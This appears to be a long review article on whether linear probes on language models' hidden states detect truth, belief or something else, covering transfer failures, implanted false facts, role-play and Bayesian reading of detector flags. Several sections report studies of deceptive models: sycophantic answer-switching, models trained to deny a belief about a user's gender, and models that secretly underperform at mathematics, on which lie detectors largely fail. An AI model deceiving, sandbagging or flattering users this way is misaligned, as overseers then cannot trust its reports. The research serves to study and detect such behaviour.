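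The hidden states make that shortcut available. The structured data was in a format called JSON, and a linear probe on Llama's hidden states distinguished prompts in the JSON task from the others with an AUROC of 1.0. Rathmayr and colleagues scored each generator separately, but this doesn't remove the shortcut, because each generator's responses still mix the three tasks.

Within each task, a plain linear probe still picked up some signal, scoring between 0.64 and 0.69 when the team chose its layer for that task. But detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth did little better than guessing on SQuAD, another collection of questions about supplied passages. The linear probe scored 0.51, ReDeEP 0.52 and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier 0.55. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules and testing it on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it.

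Their figures for SQuAD come from one older model, and some other probes have transferred better. Obeso and colleagues' probes for invented details also worked on mathematics problems, perhaps because the answers used to train them covered varied subjects.

### Other kinds of falsehood

The most systematic study of transfer so far proposes that both sides are partly right. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, suggest that a model's hidden states contain some directions that indicate truth in nearly every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. They tested this mainly on the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B, using five types of truth:

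- **Definitional**, such as "A triangle has three sides".
- **Empirical**, such as the boiling point of water at sea level.
- **Logical**, such as a valid inference from two premises.
- **Fictional**, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*.
- **Ethical**, where the "true" examples describe acceptable behaviour, such as giving a jury correct information.

Linear probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the type they were trained on, and also transferred well to the other four. They did well on only some of three earlier tests in which models lie to achieve a goal, such as hiding insider trading.

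The probes almost completely failed on two other kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, and as honest if it kept its own.

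In the expectation-inverted test, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they broke that instruction. Probes trained on this test scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, worse than chance, as one might expect when the labels reverse true and false.

The failure on sycophancy shows that a probe trained on plain facts can't be relied on to detect when a model has given up its own answer to please a user. It doesn't show that the probes missed that many factual errors, because the test counts the new answer as a lie even when the model has switched from a wrong answer to a right one. A model might also have good reason to defer to an expert when it is unsure.

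When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it performed well on every one, including both kinds of lying that the other probes had missed. They take this as evidence that a general direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. They tested the probe on new examples from the same domains, so the result doesn't show how it would do on a kind of falsehood that was not in its training data.

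### Why some probes transfer

Researchers often compare two probes by the angle between their directions. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For probes with directions a and b, it is:

cosine similarity = a · b / (|a| |b|)

This treats every number in the hidden state as equally important. In practice, some barely vary, so they hardly affect a probe's scores whatever weights they have. Ying and colleagues found that most of the variation in their data lay along fewer than 100 directions, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. They therefore used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which includes the covariance matrix of the test data, Σ:

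Mahalanobis cosine similarity = a · Σb / √[(a · Σa)(b · Σb)]

Suppose each hidden state consists of two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 100 and 1. One probe has weights of (1, 3) and another has (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. The Mahalanobis version, which weights each number by its variance, is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes give similar scores because nearly all the variation is in the first number, which both probes weight equally.

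Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis version of cosine similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset performed on the other (R² = 0.98). Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for only 56%, so if two probes' directions look unrelated by the ordinary measure, that is weak evidence that the probes detect different things.

Ying and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation to future work, but much of it follows from the formula. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and dividing it by the square root gives their correlation. If a probe trained on the test domain is nearly always right there, another probe whose scores closely track it must be nearly always right too. The measure's uses are limited, because calculating it requires a probe trained on the test domain, and anyone with the labels to train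 that probe can use them to test the old probe directly.

### What post-training changed

Post-training seems to cause part of the separation between sycophancy and other falsehoods. Probes trained on factual and similar truths detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but with AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The probes' directions were also less similar to each other in the chat versions. Results for Qwen models were similar.

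Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is only a correlation, since post-training changes many things at once. The training that makes a chat model more likely to agree with users may also make that agreement harder for an ordinary truth probe to detect.

Training a model to lie can cause a similar problem. *Did You Lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to give false answers, whose written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie, but every detector based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training.

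### Whether a general direction would be enough

The success of a probe trained on every domain is limited evidence that the domains share a truth signal, because the probe may have combined separate signals. Suppose that truth moves hidden states along (1, 0) in one domain and along (0, 1) in another. A probe trained on either domain would do no better than guessing on the other, but a probe with the direction (1, 1) would work on both. That probe would still fail in a third domain where truth moved hidden states perpendicular to (1, 1). Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a probe could combine many separate signals in this way.

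Ying and colleagues consider this a possible explanation of their own general direction. They found directions that worked in only one domain by repeatedly training a probe, removing its direction from the hidden states and training another. When they added these narrow directions to Llama 8B's hidden states, most of them strengthened the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones on factual questions, while the general direction weakened it. The effects were small, but they give some reason to doubt that the model uses the general direction when it answers.

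Some of the signal is evidently shared, however, since probes trained on only one of the five truth types worked on the others, and Liu and colleagues' probes did better than chance on new kinds of task. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements in the five-type study, so they may all contain similar clues. A failed transfer also doesn't prove that the information is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a case in which a probe failed even though the truth could still be recovered perfectly from the same hidden states.

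The evidence better supports the view that models have a partly shared truth signal, strongest for plain factual statements, mixed with signals that work only in particular domains. A direction that works in every domain may exist, but the methods that have come closest to finding one needed labelled examples from every domain they were meant to cover. Such labels don't exist for questions that nobody can yet answer, where a warning would be most valuable.

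Engineers face a milder version of this problem when they use an instrument outside its calibrated range. If they check a thermocouple at the melting points of silver (961.78 °C) and gold (1064.18 °C), they can reasonably trust it at 1,000 °C, because its voltage changes smoothly with temperature. At 1,300 °C they would be extrapolating, but they would at least know they had left the calibrated range.

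Statements don't fall on a single scale like this. A probe trained on statements about cities and chemical elements may work on statements about companies but fail on statements containing the word "not". Perplexity could give some warning that a text is unlike the training material, but it would not have flagged the translated statements in Haller and colleagues' study, which had low perplexity even though the truth signal weakened.

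## Whether probes detect truth or what the model believes

Even a probe that worked on every subject might be detecting something other than truth. A probe reads hidden states, which the model computes from only its weights and the text it receives. The weights come from training on text. A fact about the world can therefore affect a probe's score only if it has influenced the training text, the input text, or the probe's labels.

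Two worlds could differ only in whether a certain clerk was born on 3 May or 4 May 1871, with no text in either world giving the date. Training the same model in both worlds would produce identical weights, and "The clerk was born on 3 May" would produce identical hidden states. The same probe would therefore give the statement the same score in both worlds, although it is true in only one.

The argument limits only how much information the hidden states contain, not which part of that information a probe picks up. It therefore does not follow that a probe can at best detect model belief, meaning what a model represents as true and uses in its answers, whether or not it is true.

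If a probe trained on correct labels learns to detect something other than the model's beliefs, it could in principle be more accurate than those beliefs. Suppose a model has learned from many websites that people use only 10% of their brains, and represents this as true. Its hidden states might also mark the claim as typical of self-help books. If most claims of that type in the probe's training data were labeled "false", the probe could correctly flag this one, using knowledge from the labels that the model lacked. The probe could also be less accurate than the model's beliefs, if it learned a feature that accompanies truth in its training data but not elsewhere.

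### What a perfect belief detector would flag

Suppose, then, that a detector flags exactly those statements that the model represents as false. There are four cases:

| The statement is | The model represents it as | The belief detector | Result for a reader who wants the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Stays silent | Correct silence |
| True | False | Flags it | False alarm |
| False | True | Stays silent | Missed error |
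| False | False | Flags it | Correct warning |

If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, the detector misses the error in "The capital is Sydney" and wrongly flags "The capital is Canberra" as false. The detector is working correctly in both cases, because its output matches the model's belief.

A detector that reads a model's beliefs perfectly can therefore still be mediocre at detecting its errors. Suppose a model writes 100 false statements, 60 of which it represents as true, and 900 true statements, 45 of which it represents as false. The detector catches 40% of the false statements and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, which gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.40 − 0.05)/2, or about 0.68.

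The table leaves out statements about which the model has no settled belief, such as a guess at a stranger's birthday. A detector with graded scores might place these somewhere in the middle, and whether it flagged them would depend on the threshold.

True statements can also mislead. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without stating anything false. Such statements belong in the first row, where even a perfect detector of truth or belief would flag nothing.

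### The dispute over whether models have beliefs

All this assumes that language models have beliefs, which some researchers deny. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction rather than for true beliefs, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Tracking which statements are true might similarly help a model predict text. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Goldstein and Levinstein reject the related objection that models rely only on memorization and shallow shortcuts.

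These replies show that the sceptics' argument is not decisive, but they don't show that any model has beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann accept this, and in their post about the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023), they say that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

The usual ways of measuring human beliefs are little help in settling it. An experimenter can offer someone a dollar if one statement is true or a dollar if another is, and see which bet the person takes. A language model can't receive the dollar, and there is no clear reason to think that it would want one. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and change a model's internal states far more precisely than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks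 sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They give four criteria for calling a representation a belief:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right on subjects where the model should have learned the truth.
- **Coherence.** It obeys logic, at least roughly, and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded without a change of meaning.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works across subjects.
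- **Use.** The model relies on it, in the way one would expect of a belief, when producing its output.

Each criterion is a matter of degree. The more fully a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. If nothing inside a model meets them, Herrmann and Levinstein think it probably isn't helpful to talk about the model's beliefs.

Beliefs can be false, but Herrmann and Levinstein justify the accuracy criterion by comparing a model to a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter has to assume the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before working out what the speaker thinks about anything else. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on deceptive text could reasonably believe falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

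### How probes fare on the four criteria

Probes do best on accuracy. Many reach AUROCs above 0.95 on short factual statements like those in their training data. But accuracy can only be tested on settled questions, where true statements are usually also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth and get the same score. Claims such as "humans have free will" might separate truth from these properties, but people disagree about how to label such claims.

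Testing a probe for coherence doesn't require statements labeled true or false. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent representation should give the two possibilities probabilities that add up to 1. Early probes failed a basic version of this test when Levinstein and Herrmann added negations. But coherence alone is not enough to identify belief, as researchers found with contrast-consistent search. A probe that tracks what most Westerners believe, for example, may be about as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

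Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested a further kind of coherence, which is whether a probe's score responds sensibly to evidence. They placed premises before a statement, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter, followed by a claim about which month has the shortest days there. They measured the effect of the premises as

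premise effect = score with the premises − score without them

Relevant premises strongly affected probe scores. For one logistic regression probe on Llama 2 7B, trained on texts that included premises, claims scored 0.50 on average without premises, 0.92 with supporting premises and 0.10 with contradicting premises.

Irrelevant text also changed the probes' scores. The team replaced the premises with unrelated ones and divided the size of the change by the usual effect of relevant premises. This ratio would be 0 for a perfectly coherent probe. For probes trained on texts without premises, it was between about 0.8 and 1.2, so unrelated sentences changed their scores roughly as much as relevant ones did. Premises made of random characters had similar effects. Training on texts with premises reduced the ratio for unrelated sentences, but only to between about 0.6 and 0.8.

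Uniformity is also only partly met, because probes carry over well between some subjects and kinds of falsehood but not others. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this criterion as partly practical. A model could track truth differently in each subject, but researchers would then have no general way to find out what it believed about a new subject.

Use is the hardest criterion to test, because a linear probe may detect information that has no effect on the network's output. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that a simple type of network can separate two groups of inputs at one layer and then erase the difference at a later one.

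Researchers therefore change the hidden states and see whether the output changes appropriately. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model uses the representation. But belief doesn't determine behaviour by itself, because a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both benefit from accurate beliefs but would give opposite answers.

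Schouten and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by changing one statement's hidden states and measuring the effect on another statement. In Llama 2 13B, they pushed the hidden states of premises towards "false" along the direction their probes had found. The scores of claims that followed from the premises fell, by about ten percentage points at most, and the scores of claims that the premises contradicted rose. This is some of the best evidence that models use the direction in reasoning, but the effect is modest, and the direction also responds to irrelevant text.

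### Rival accounts of what probes detect

No probe fully meets the criteria, so a probe's score may reflect something close to belief rather than belief itself. One candidate is plausibility, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. Marks and Tegmark ruled out its simplest form when they showed that probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance on some sets of statements. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a version that is harder to rule out, in which probes for correctness detect the total probability the model assigns to an answer across all the ways of expressing it.

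They call all the continuations that lead to the same answer its basin, and their total probability the basin's mass. If "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and other phrasings of that answer have a combined probability of 60%, the mass of the Canberra basin is 0.6. Before the model answers, the hidden state should reflect how concentrated the masses are:

concentration = m₁² + m₂² + …

If a model's possible answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance that two sampled answers agree is 0.46. After the model gives an answer, its hidden state should reflect how probable that answer was compared with the others.

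The first prediction was fairly accurate. Given two new questions, linear probes identified the one whose answers were more concentrated 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

A more revealing experiment tested the second prediction. The team trained probes on pairs of right and wrong answers, always with correct labels. The right answer in each pair had much more mass than the wrong one for some probes, and less for others. If probes learned correctness, both groups should have done well on new questions. The first group chose right answers more often than a simple method based on average token log-probabilities, but the second group did worse than that method.

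The team also trained probes on pairs in which both answers were wrong, labelling the more probable one as positive. Although these labels carried no information about correctness, the probes chose right answers more often than the log-probability method did on two of the question sets. A good score on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth, because the answers a model prefers are often right.

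But mass can't easily explain every result. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers and found large gains, even on some questions where a wrong answer dominated the samples. A probe that favoured the answer with the most mass would have chosen the wrong one on those questions. The conflict experiment shows that mass is a prominent feature that a probe can easily learn to use, but not that it is the only one.

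Yu and colleagues' account also weakens some of the evidence that models use the directions probes find. They added a fixed direction meant to favour correct answers to the hidden states of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. It favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong. Ying and colleagues found something similar in Llama 8B with directions specific to one type of truth. These had little effect when a wrong answer was initially more probable, but raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 10% when the right answer was already much more probable. An intervention that mainly strengthens the answer that is already more probable gives little evidence that a direction represents truth.

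A probe might instead detect what a speaker would be expected to say. Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted test separates this from literal truth by using an instruction to be dishonest, which makes true statements count as lies. A probe that detected only literal truth would get this test almost entirely backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while one that detected only whether a statement fitted the instruction would score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts did little better than guessing. The instruction seems to have disrupted the signal, so that it no longer corresponded well to either literal truth or what the instruction called for.

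von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used characters whose views contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, had people review them, and tested eight existing probes. Many failed, especially when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. A probe that only recognized the character's prompt could separate a conspiracy theorist's claims from an ordinary assistant's, but within one character's answers that clue disappears.

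### Implanting false facts

A more direct way to separate truth from belief is to change what a model has learned without changing the facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is about 350 °F. Others were plausible news events, subtle technical errors or obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

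For each false fact, a language model wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, and then thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the fact in a persuasive prompt and editing the model's weights directly.

Training on documents often produced something that behaved like belief. A model trained on the cake fact used 450 °F when writing software for an oven. Models kept most implanted facts through four rounds of argument with another model, and telling them that their training had included something false made them only slightly less committed. They held obvious falsehoods less firmly. The gravity model, for example, used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked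 to find the error in a text.

The team then trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. They counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. This happened at a high rate for most kinds of fact, though not for the most obvious falsehoods. The real facts had not changed, so in these cases the probe's classifications followed the model's training instead of the truth.

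The result is strong evidence against the view that such a probe detects truth, but it doesn't prove that the probe detects belief. Thousands of documents about baking at 450 °F also make that temperature a more likely continuation, so a probe that detected plausibility would reverse its verdict too. The persuasive prompts also reversed the probe's verdicts, although the model often abandoned the prompted claims under pressure. For those claims, the probe may have detected what the model accepted only during the conversation.

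Slocum and colleagues also designed a probe to detect the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 facts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every fact. The probe identified most of the false facts, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

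The model may still have believed the falsehoods that the probe identified. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe relied partly on features linked to how normal a text seems. It may have detected what kind of text the model learned a claim from, which is useful but doesn't show that the model disbelieved the claim.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to accept any fact placed between special markers in its prompt, rather than training a separate model for each fact. On simple questions about facts it hadn't been trained on, Qwen3-8B acted on the false fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time before this training. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

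They looked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state in a middle layer will influence the final output and translates that influence into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared well above their usual level when the prompt contained a false fact. In the retrained model, they appeared about as strongly for false facts as for true ones. This method doesn't learn from statements labelled true or false, so it can't pick up the same accidental correlates as a probe. Its results agree with those of Slocum and colleagues and lend them useful support.

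The evidence is limited because the lens, which Sutradhar and Roger fitted to the original model, could miss signs of disbelief that retraining had moved elsewhere in the hidden states. The retrained model also gave up its claims more readily when challenged than models trained on a single fact. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the measured rate of belief. But this training directly optimized one of the team's measures, which they warn makes the measures harder to trust.

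### Playing a role

Models can also assert falsehoods while playing a character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared false statements that a historical person would have accepted with false ones on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. They used ten historical figures and five general characters from different eras.

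They induced these characters in several ways, from a simple prompt to Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written account of the character's worldview. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in many other situations.

The team used truth probes to measure how far false statements had moved towards the region of true ones, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. They also challenged the models' claims and tested whether the models relied on those claims in later reasoning. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

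| Training | Shift in probe score | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on example answers played its characters convincingly, but its internal states barely changed, and it usually gave up a false claim when challenged. It wasn't simply inclined to back down, since it defended statements that were both true and acceptable to the character 65% of the time. Prompting also changed the internal states very little. In shallow role-play, a truth probe can therefore still mark a statement as false while the model asserts it in character.

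The comparison with emergent misalignment is less direct because the team tested it with different statements. The shift of 0.28 is for claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible, while the shifts for characters are for outdated science and similar beliefs. Even after a shift of 0.28, the average claim is still much closer to the false statements than to the true ones.

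Results for individual statements give the probes some further support. Across the historical characters, the share of claims that the model defended rose from about 7% for statements with probe scores one standard deviation below the mean to 27% for those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it appeared for 14 of the 15 characters. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

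Sturgeon and colleagues' finding about prompts seems to contradict that of Slocum and colleagues, whose prompts did reverse a probe's verdicts. The most likely explanation is that the prompts differed in content. Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 prompts arguing that a fact was true, while Sturgeon and colleagues told the model whom to imitate. A model can follow an instruction to be Darwin without treating his physics as correct. The studies also used different measures, and many individual verdicts can reverse without a corresponding average shift.

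### Models that hide what they represent

A belief detector should work best when a model states something it represents as false. Testing this requires models that verifiably do so, which are hard to make. A model trained to say that the sky is green might not be lying, because it might have come to represent the sky as green, or just learned to give that answer without representing it as either true or false.

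*Did You Lie?*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to conceal. The team therefore trained 13 new models, which all reason in writing before they answer. In one type, the model treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked for the user's gender, it reasons that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then answers that it doesn't know.

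The team kept only examples whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, and tested some models on new tasks where the belief mattered. Models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of new cases when built on one underlying model and 78% when built on another. Models that secretly underperformed at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

The researchers point out that their method is unavoidably circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore study only lies that some method can detect. Here, the evidence was in the model's written reasoning. A separate language model that read this reasoning achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, partly because the team had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed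 the belief.

The other three detectors had no such advantage. One was a probe trained on prompts that encouraged honesty or deception. Another, the "did you lie?" probe, read the model's hidden state as it answered that question. The third used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when answering 50 unrelated questions. The team first tested all the detectors on 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were prompted to lie. The detectors generally worked better on more capable models. The next table gives median results for the trained models and for the same underlying models when prompted to lie.

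| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Guessing would score 0.50 in every column. Part of the drop comes from the thresholds. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers in three quarters of pairs, but the threshold the team had set using ordinary answers no longer separated them. A better threshold would recover some of the loss, but choosing one requires examples of those lies.

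The drop also has more than one cause. The team repeated the gender test with models prompted, rather than trained, to keep the secret. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on the prompted models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training probably caused its decline on the trained ones. The other two detectors were already near chance on the prompted models, so they may be unsuited to this kind of secret.

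All 13 models came from two closely related Qwen models, and lies that arise in other ways might be easier or harder to detect. But the evidence for a hidden belief was unusually good in these cases, and current detectors still often missed the lies. The researchers conclude that such detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Which confabulations a belief detector can catch

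A model that confabulates has no aim to deceive, but it may still represent its statement as false. This can happen through random sampling, as when a model asked for Australia's capital writes "Sydney" by chance even though its hidden states favour Canberra. It can also happen when a misleading prompt causes a model to give a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly when asked plainly. A belief detector could catch both kinds of error.

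A probe is less dependable when the prompt has changed what the model represents as true as well as what it says. Slocum and colleagues' persuasive prompts did this, and Schouten and colleagues found signs that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. A false premise in a user's question might therefore affect both the answer and the probe's output.

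When a model guesses, it may have no belief for the detector to compare with its answer. A detector could still give guesses a middling score and flag them as unsupported. Measures of uncertainty often flag guesses too, since a model that is guessing tends to give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

A belief detector can catch a false statement that the model represents as false, but not a sincere error, which is a false statement that the model represents as true. Associated hallucinations and misconceptions learned from the training text may be sincere errors. A better belief detector wouldn't help with them, because it would only confirm more reliably that the model represents the false claim as true.

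A probe trained on correct labels might catch some sincere errors through other features that accompany falsehood, as in the example of the self-help claim. But Slocum and colleagues' purpose-built probe also had correct labels, and it missed most of the plausible news events they had implanted, which are the false claims a reader would find hardest to spot too.

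## What an alarm or its absence justifies believing

A warning on a model's answer should make a reader trust the answer less, and the lack of a warning may justify slightly more trust. How much trust should change depends on how often the detector flags false answers, how often it flags true ones, and how common false answers are.

### Combining a flag with the base rate

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. Let t be the true-positive rate, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are false. Then:

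chance that a flagged answer is false = tb / [tb + f(1 − b)]

chance that an unflagged answer is false = (1 − t)b / [(1 − t)b + (1 − f)(1 − b)]

The rule is simpler when written in odds, which are the chance of falsehood divided by the chance of truth:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a detector flags a fraction t of false answers and a fraction f of true ones, a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is false by the likelihood ratio t/f. The absence of a flag multiplies those odds by (1 − t)/(1 − f). For a detector that flags 60% of false answers and 10% of true ones, a flag multiplies the odds by 6. The absence of a flag multiplies them by about 0.44, which is a weaker change.

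The chance that a flagged answer is false depends on how often the model's answers are false. Suppose a detector flags 60% of false answers and 10% of true ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is false by 6. If half of the model's answers are false, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 6, which is an 86% chance that the answer is false. If only 5% are false, the same detector's flag raises the odds from 1/19 to 6/19, a chance of just 24%. Among 1,000 answers at that lower rate, the detector would correctly flag 30 of the 50 false ones but also flag 95 of the 950 true ones, so about three quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

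### An example with famous subjects

Errors also differ in how easy they are to detect. Cheang and colleagues found associated errors much harder to detect than unassociated ones. When they asked LLaMA-3-8B about the most popular subjects in their data, 52% of its answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. The flag rates in the next table are illustrative, but they are likewise lower for associated errors.

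| Type of answer | Number | Flag rate | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 10% | 5.2 | 46.8 |
| Unassociated error | 34 | 80% | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Associated error | 14 | 15% | 2.1 | 11.9 |
| Total | 100 | – | 34.5 | 65.5 |

Of the 34.5 flagged answers, 29.3 are false, so an alarm raises the chance of error from 48% to 85%. Of the 65.5 unflagged answers, 18.7 are false, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance to about 29%. Associated errors make up 11.9 of the 18.7 undetected errors, or about 64%, compared with 29% of all errors before detection.

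The improvement comes almost entirely from removing unassociated errors. There were 27 associated errors for every 100 correct answers before detection, and there are still 25 among the unflagged answers. The absence of an alarm is therefore almost no evidence that an answer about a famous person is free of plausible mistakes.

Adding a second detector of the same type helps less than the overall likelihood ratio suggests. Suppose the second detector has the same flag rates as the first and, within each type of answer, its flags are independent of the first's. Applying the overall likelihood ratio of 0.43 twice gives a 15% chance that an answer is false when neither detector flags it. Counting the answers by type gives 21%, because both detectors tend to miss the same type of error. Associated errors would make up 88% of the errors that neither detector flags.

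An unflagged answer can be much less trustworthy when its subject is obscure. In the lowest popularity band, where only 5% of the model's answers were correct, about 81% of unflagged answers would be false at the same flag rates. An unflagged answer about an obscure person would be nearly as likely to be false as a flagged answer about a famous one.

### Costs and thresholds

Flag rates depend on the threshold, and AUROC doesn't determine where the threshold should be. The earlier example of four false and five true statements has an AUROC of 0.80 whatever the threshold, but the best threshold depends on what each mistake costs:

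| Threshold | Missed errors | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | Cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 30 |

If a detector gives well-calibrated probabilities, there is a simple rule for setting the threshold. Let p be the chance that an answer is false, M the cost of missing an error and A the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the answer unflagged costs pM on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)A, so flagging is cheaper when

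p > A / (A + M)

If a false alarm wastes one minute and a missed error wastes 19, the program should flag any answer with more than a 5% chance of being false. If both waste the same amount of time, the threshold is 50%.

Whether a published result is good enough can also depend on how much harm wrong answers do. Obeso and colleagues thought their model lost too many right answers when a probe made it reply "I don't know". But it avoided about 46 wrong answers for every 11 right ones it lost, so using the probe is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 11/46, or about a quarter, as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be the case for someone checking drug doses.

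A detector's probabilities need correcting if errors become more or less common. Suppose that a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of falsehood, or odds of 4 to 1, in a test with equal numbers of true and false answers. If only 5% of answers are false in normal use, the odds fall to 4 to 19, or about a 17% chance. This correction assumes that the model still makes the same kinds of errors and that only their number has changed.

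A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many errors. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes to flag invented details in long answers from Gemma-3-12B. The probe that classified claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. In use, with a threshold of 0.7, 85% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 56% of the errors.

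The team hadn't tuned this threshold for the final test, so a lower one might have caught more errors while raising more false alarms. The task was also harder than in validation, where another language model had already marked where each claim began and ended. In use, a separate probe had to find the claims, and the classifier was reading the hidden states of a model that had received further training.

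### Calibrating the diagnostic

A truthfulness probe needs calibration, but unlike a self-validating thermocouple, it has no built-in reference standard. It can only generalize from claims that people or search tools have already checked to claims they haven't.

The main benefit of probes is lower cost. Prasad and colleagues trained their probes on claims labeled by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. They also needed to score a very large number of attempted corrections during the first 300 steps of further training. They estimate that scoring these with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, while probes cost about $3,800, roughly a ninetieth as much.

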